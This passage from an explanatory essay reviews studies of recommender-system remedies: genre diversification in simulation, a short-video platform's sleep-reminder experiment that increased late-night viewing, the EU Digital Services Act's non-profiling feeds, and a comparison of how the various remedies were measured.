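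Neither method necessarily introduces a user to anything outside their known tastes. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) proposes two methods that might. One recommends the most popular items within each genre, so that a few blockbusters don't fill every list. The other gives more prominence to niche items.

They tested both in a simulation. Each item has a quality q and a position g on a scale of genres, and each user has a preferred position p on that scale. A user's benefit from an item is its quality minus its distance from her preferred position, q − |p − g|. She can't observe quality or genre exactly, so she combines her own rough impression with the recommendation. The researchers measured the filter bubble by dividing the differences between users' average genres by the variety within each user's consumption.

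Recommendations based on past consumption weakened the simulated filter bubble, but only by pushing all users towards the same blockbusters. They barely changed how varied each user's consumption was. Recommending popular items from every genre made each user's consumption significantly more varied but made users more alike. Favouring niche items made each user's consumption more varied and users more different from one another.

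In this model, recommendations change users' beliefs about items but not their tastes. A simulated jazz fan who is shown a sea shanty chooses it only if she expects to enjoy it. A real jazz fan might ignore a whole row of recommended shanties for months, or learn to love them, and we can't use the simulation to estimate how often either would happen.

### A reminder to go to bed

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese short-video platform that explored by accident. For a week in spring 2022, the platform ran an experiment to discourage people from watching late at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost ended once a user had received one reminder.

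The researchers analysed 100,000 users from each of the treatment and control groups. About 18% of the treatment users and 2% of the control users received a reminder. During the campaign, the treatment group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. The boost ended with the campaign, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared. Among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week, the two groups used it equally.

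Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. On their account, the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos, and it showed them too few to correct the estimate. The reminders drew responses that it would not otherwise have collected. It then updated its estimates and gave those users feeds they found harder to leave.

The increase itself is well supported, since the platform assigned users at random and the sample was enormous. The explanation is an inference, because the researchers didn't observe the recommender's estimates of anyone's tastes. They offer three main pieces of evidence:

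- The mix of recommended videos changed, and stayed changed, most strongly towards categories that tend to appear in the same feeds as celebrity videos.
- Viewing of live broadcasts, which a different system handles, did not increase.
- The share of celebrity videos rose most among people who had previously received a moderate number, about whom the system presumably had the most to learn.

The third point is weak because none of the differences between these groups was statistically significant. The first is puzzling because celebrity videos increased less than videos about games. In the eight weeks after the campaign, people in the treatment group received about 2% more celebrity videos per day, which is less than one extra every five days, and almost 7% more videos about games, which is more than one extra every day. If the system had mainly learned that people like celebrities, we might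 expect celebrity videos to increase the most.

Another explanation is that people who stayed up later one week kept doing so, and that the feed contains more games at 3 a.m. than at lunchtime. The platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, so the mix of videos could have changed because people were watching at different hours, even if the system had learned nothing about their tastes. Comparing what the two groups received at the same hour would help settle this.

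The researchers also estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw a reminder because of the boost. This percentage is probably too high, because they divide the increase by average late-night use across the whole sample. About a third of the sample never opened the app at those hours, which lowers that average, and the boost could reach only people who did.

If the researchers' explanation is right, exploration did what its supporters hope: it gave the system fresh data and corrected its mistaken picture of users. But that picture only covered what people would watch, and the platform used it to keep them watching at 3 a.m. Nobody asked users whether they were glad to have kept watching. More accurate predictions may have made things worse for those who wanted to go to bed. A platform that explores in order to serve people better also has to change what it ranks for.

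### Feeds without a profile

Ruth could also ask the platform to ignore her record. Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to assess someone's interests, behaviour or similar characteristics. Platforms don't have to make this version the default.

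It also doesn't specify what should replace the profile. A platform might show Ruth the newest posts from accounts she follows or the most popular videos in her country, and these would give her very different feeds. The newest-first feed still depends on her past choices. If she followed forty cycling accounts five years ago and has since lost interest, it will be full of cycling posts until she unfollows those accounts.

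In the experiments already described, a newest-first feed contained less outrage on Bluesky and matched people's stated wishes about as well as the engagement feed on Twitter. But showing everyone the most popular titles reduced engagement in the Netflix simulation, and in the experiment with news articles, random recommendations scored lower than both personalised kinds on every measure, including whether people felt better off. Ruth therefore seems to lose least from removing her profile where she has already chosen whom to follow, and most where the system has to choose from a whole catalogue.

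A newest-first feed can also reduce how much people use a platform. Luo and colleagues cite experiments in which people either left Facebook or switched to a newest-first feed, and put the reductions in use and engagement at roughly 20 to 50%. Some users would welcome that, since many people in the time-limit experiment restricted their own use.

In these experiments, researchers decided who got which feed. Article 38 leaves that decision to users, and people who look for the setting may dislike personalization much more than average. A platform would therefore learn little about the option's effects by comparing them with everyone else. It could learn more by telling a random half of its users that the setting exists and comparing the two halves.

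### Success by which measure?

The field tests measured different things, which makes it hard to say which remedy works best.

| Remedy | Who took part | Clicks or use | What people said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics stated at sign-up | 99 students who finished, four weeks | No detectable change in listening time | More satisfied only in combination with collaborative filtering |
| Written requests to a feed | About 131,000 Threads users, no control group | 4 to 9% more visits | Not measured |
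| Ideal preferences | 2,504 people, one article each | 40% chose to read, against 52% | Less enjoyable, but left them better off |
| Diversified feed | 2,000 Bluesky users in three groups, eight weeks | No significant change in posts, likes or shares | More enjoyable than the engagement feed after the election |
| Sleep reminders | 200,000 users, nine weeks | 15% more late-night use during the campaign | Not measured |

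A company that judged these remedies only by usage might choose the sleep reminders, even though they failed to do what they were meant to do. It would probably reject ranking by ideal preferences, the remedy with the clearest evidence that people felt better off.

Few of the tests measured variety or retention. Yang and colleagues found that adding unfamiliar podcasts to the home page caused a 127.5% increase in the share of listening that went to podcasts people hadn't subscribed to, with no detectable loss of listening on their chosen topics. This is some evidence that a service can widen what people hear without ignoring what they asked for. In the experiment with ideal preferences, researchers asked people whether they would come back but did not track whether they did.

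Other remedies haven't reached real users. Researchers have tested the two methods for widening consumption, and the method that infers value from return visits, only in simulations. They tested the systems for repairing an assistant's memory on invented users, and those for deciding when to ask a question on set tasks. The test of ranking by stated preference on Twitter came closer to real use, since real people judged real tweets, but nobody used the resulting feed.
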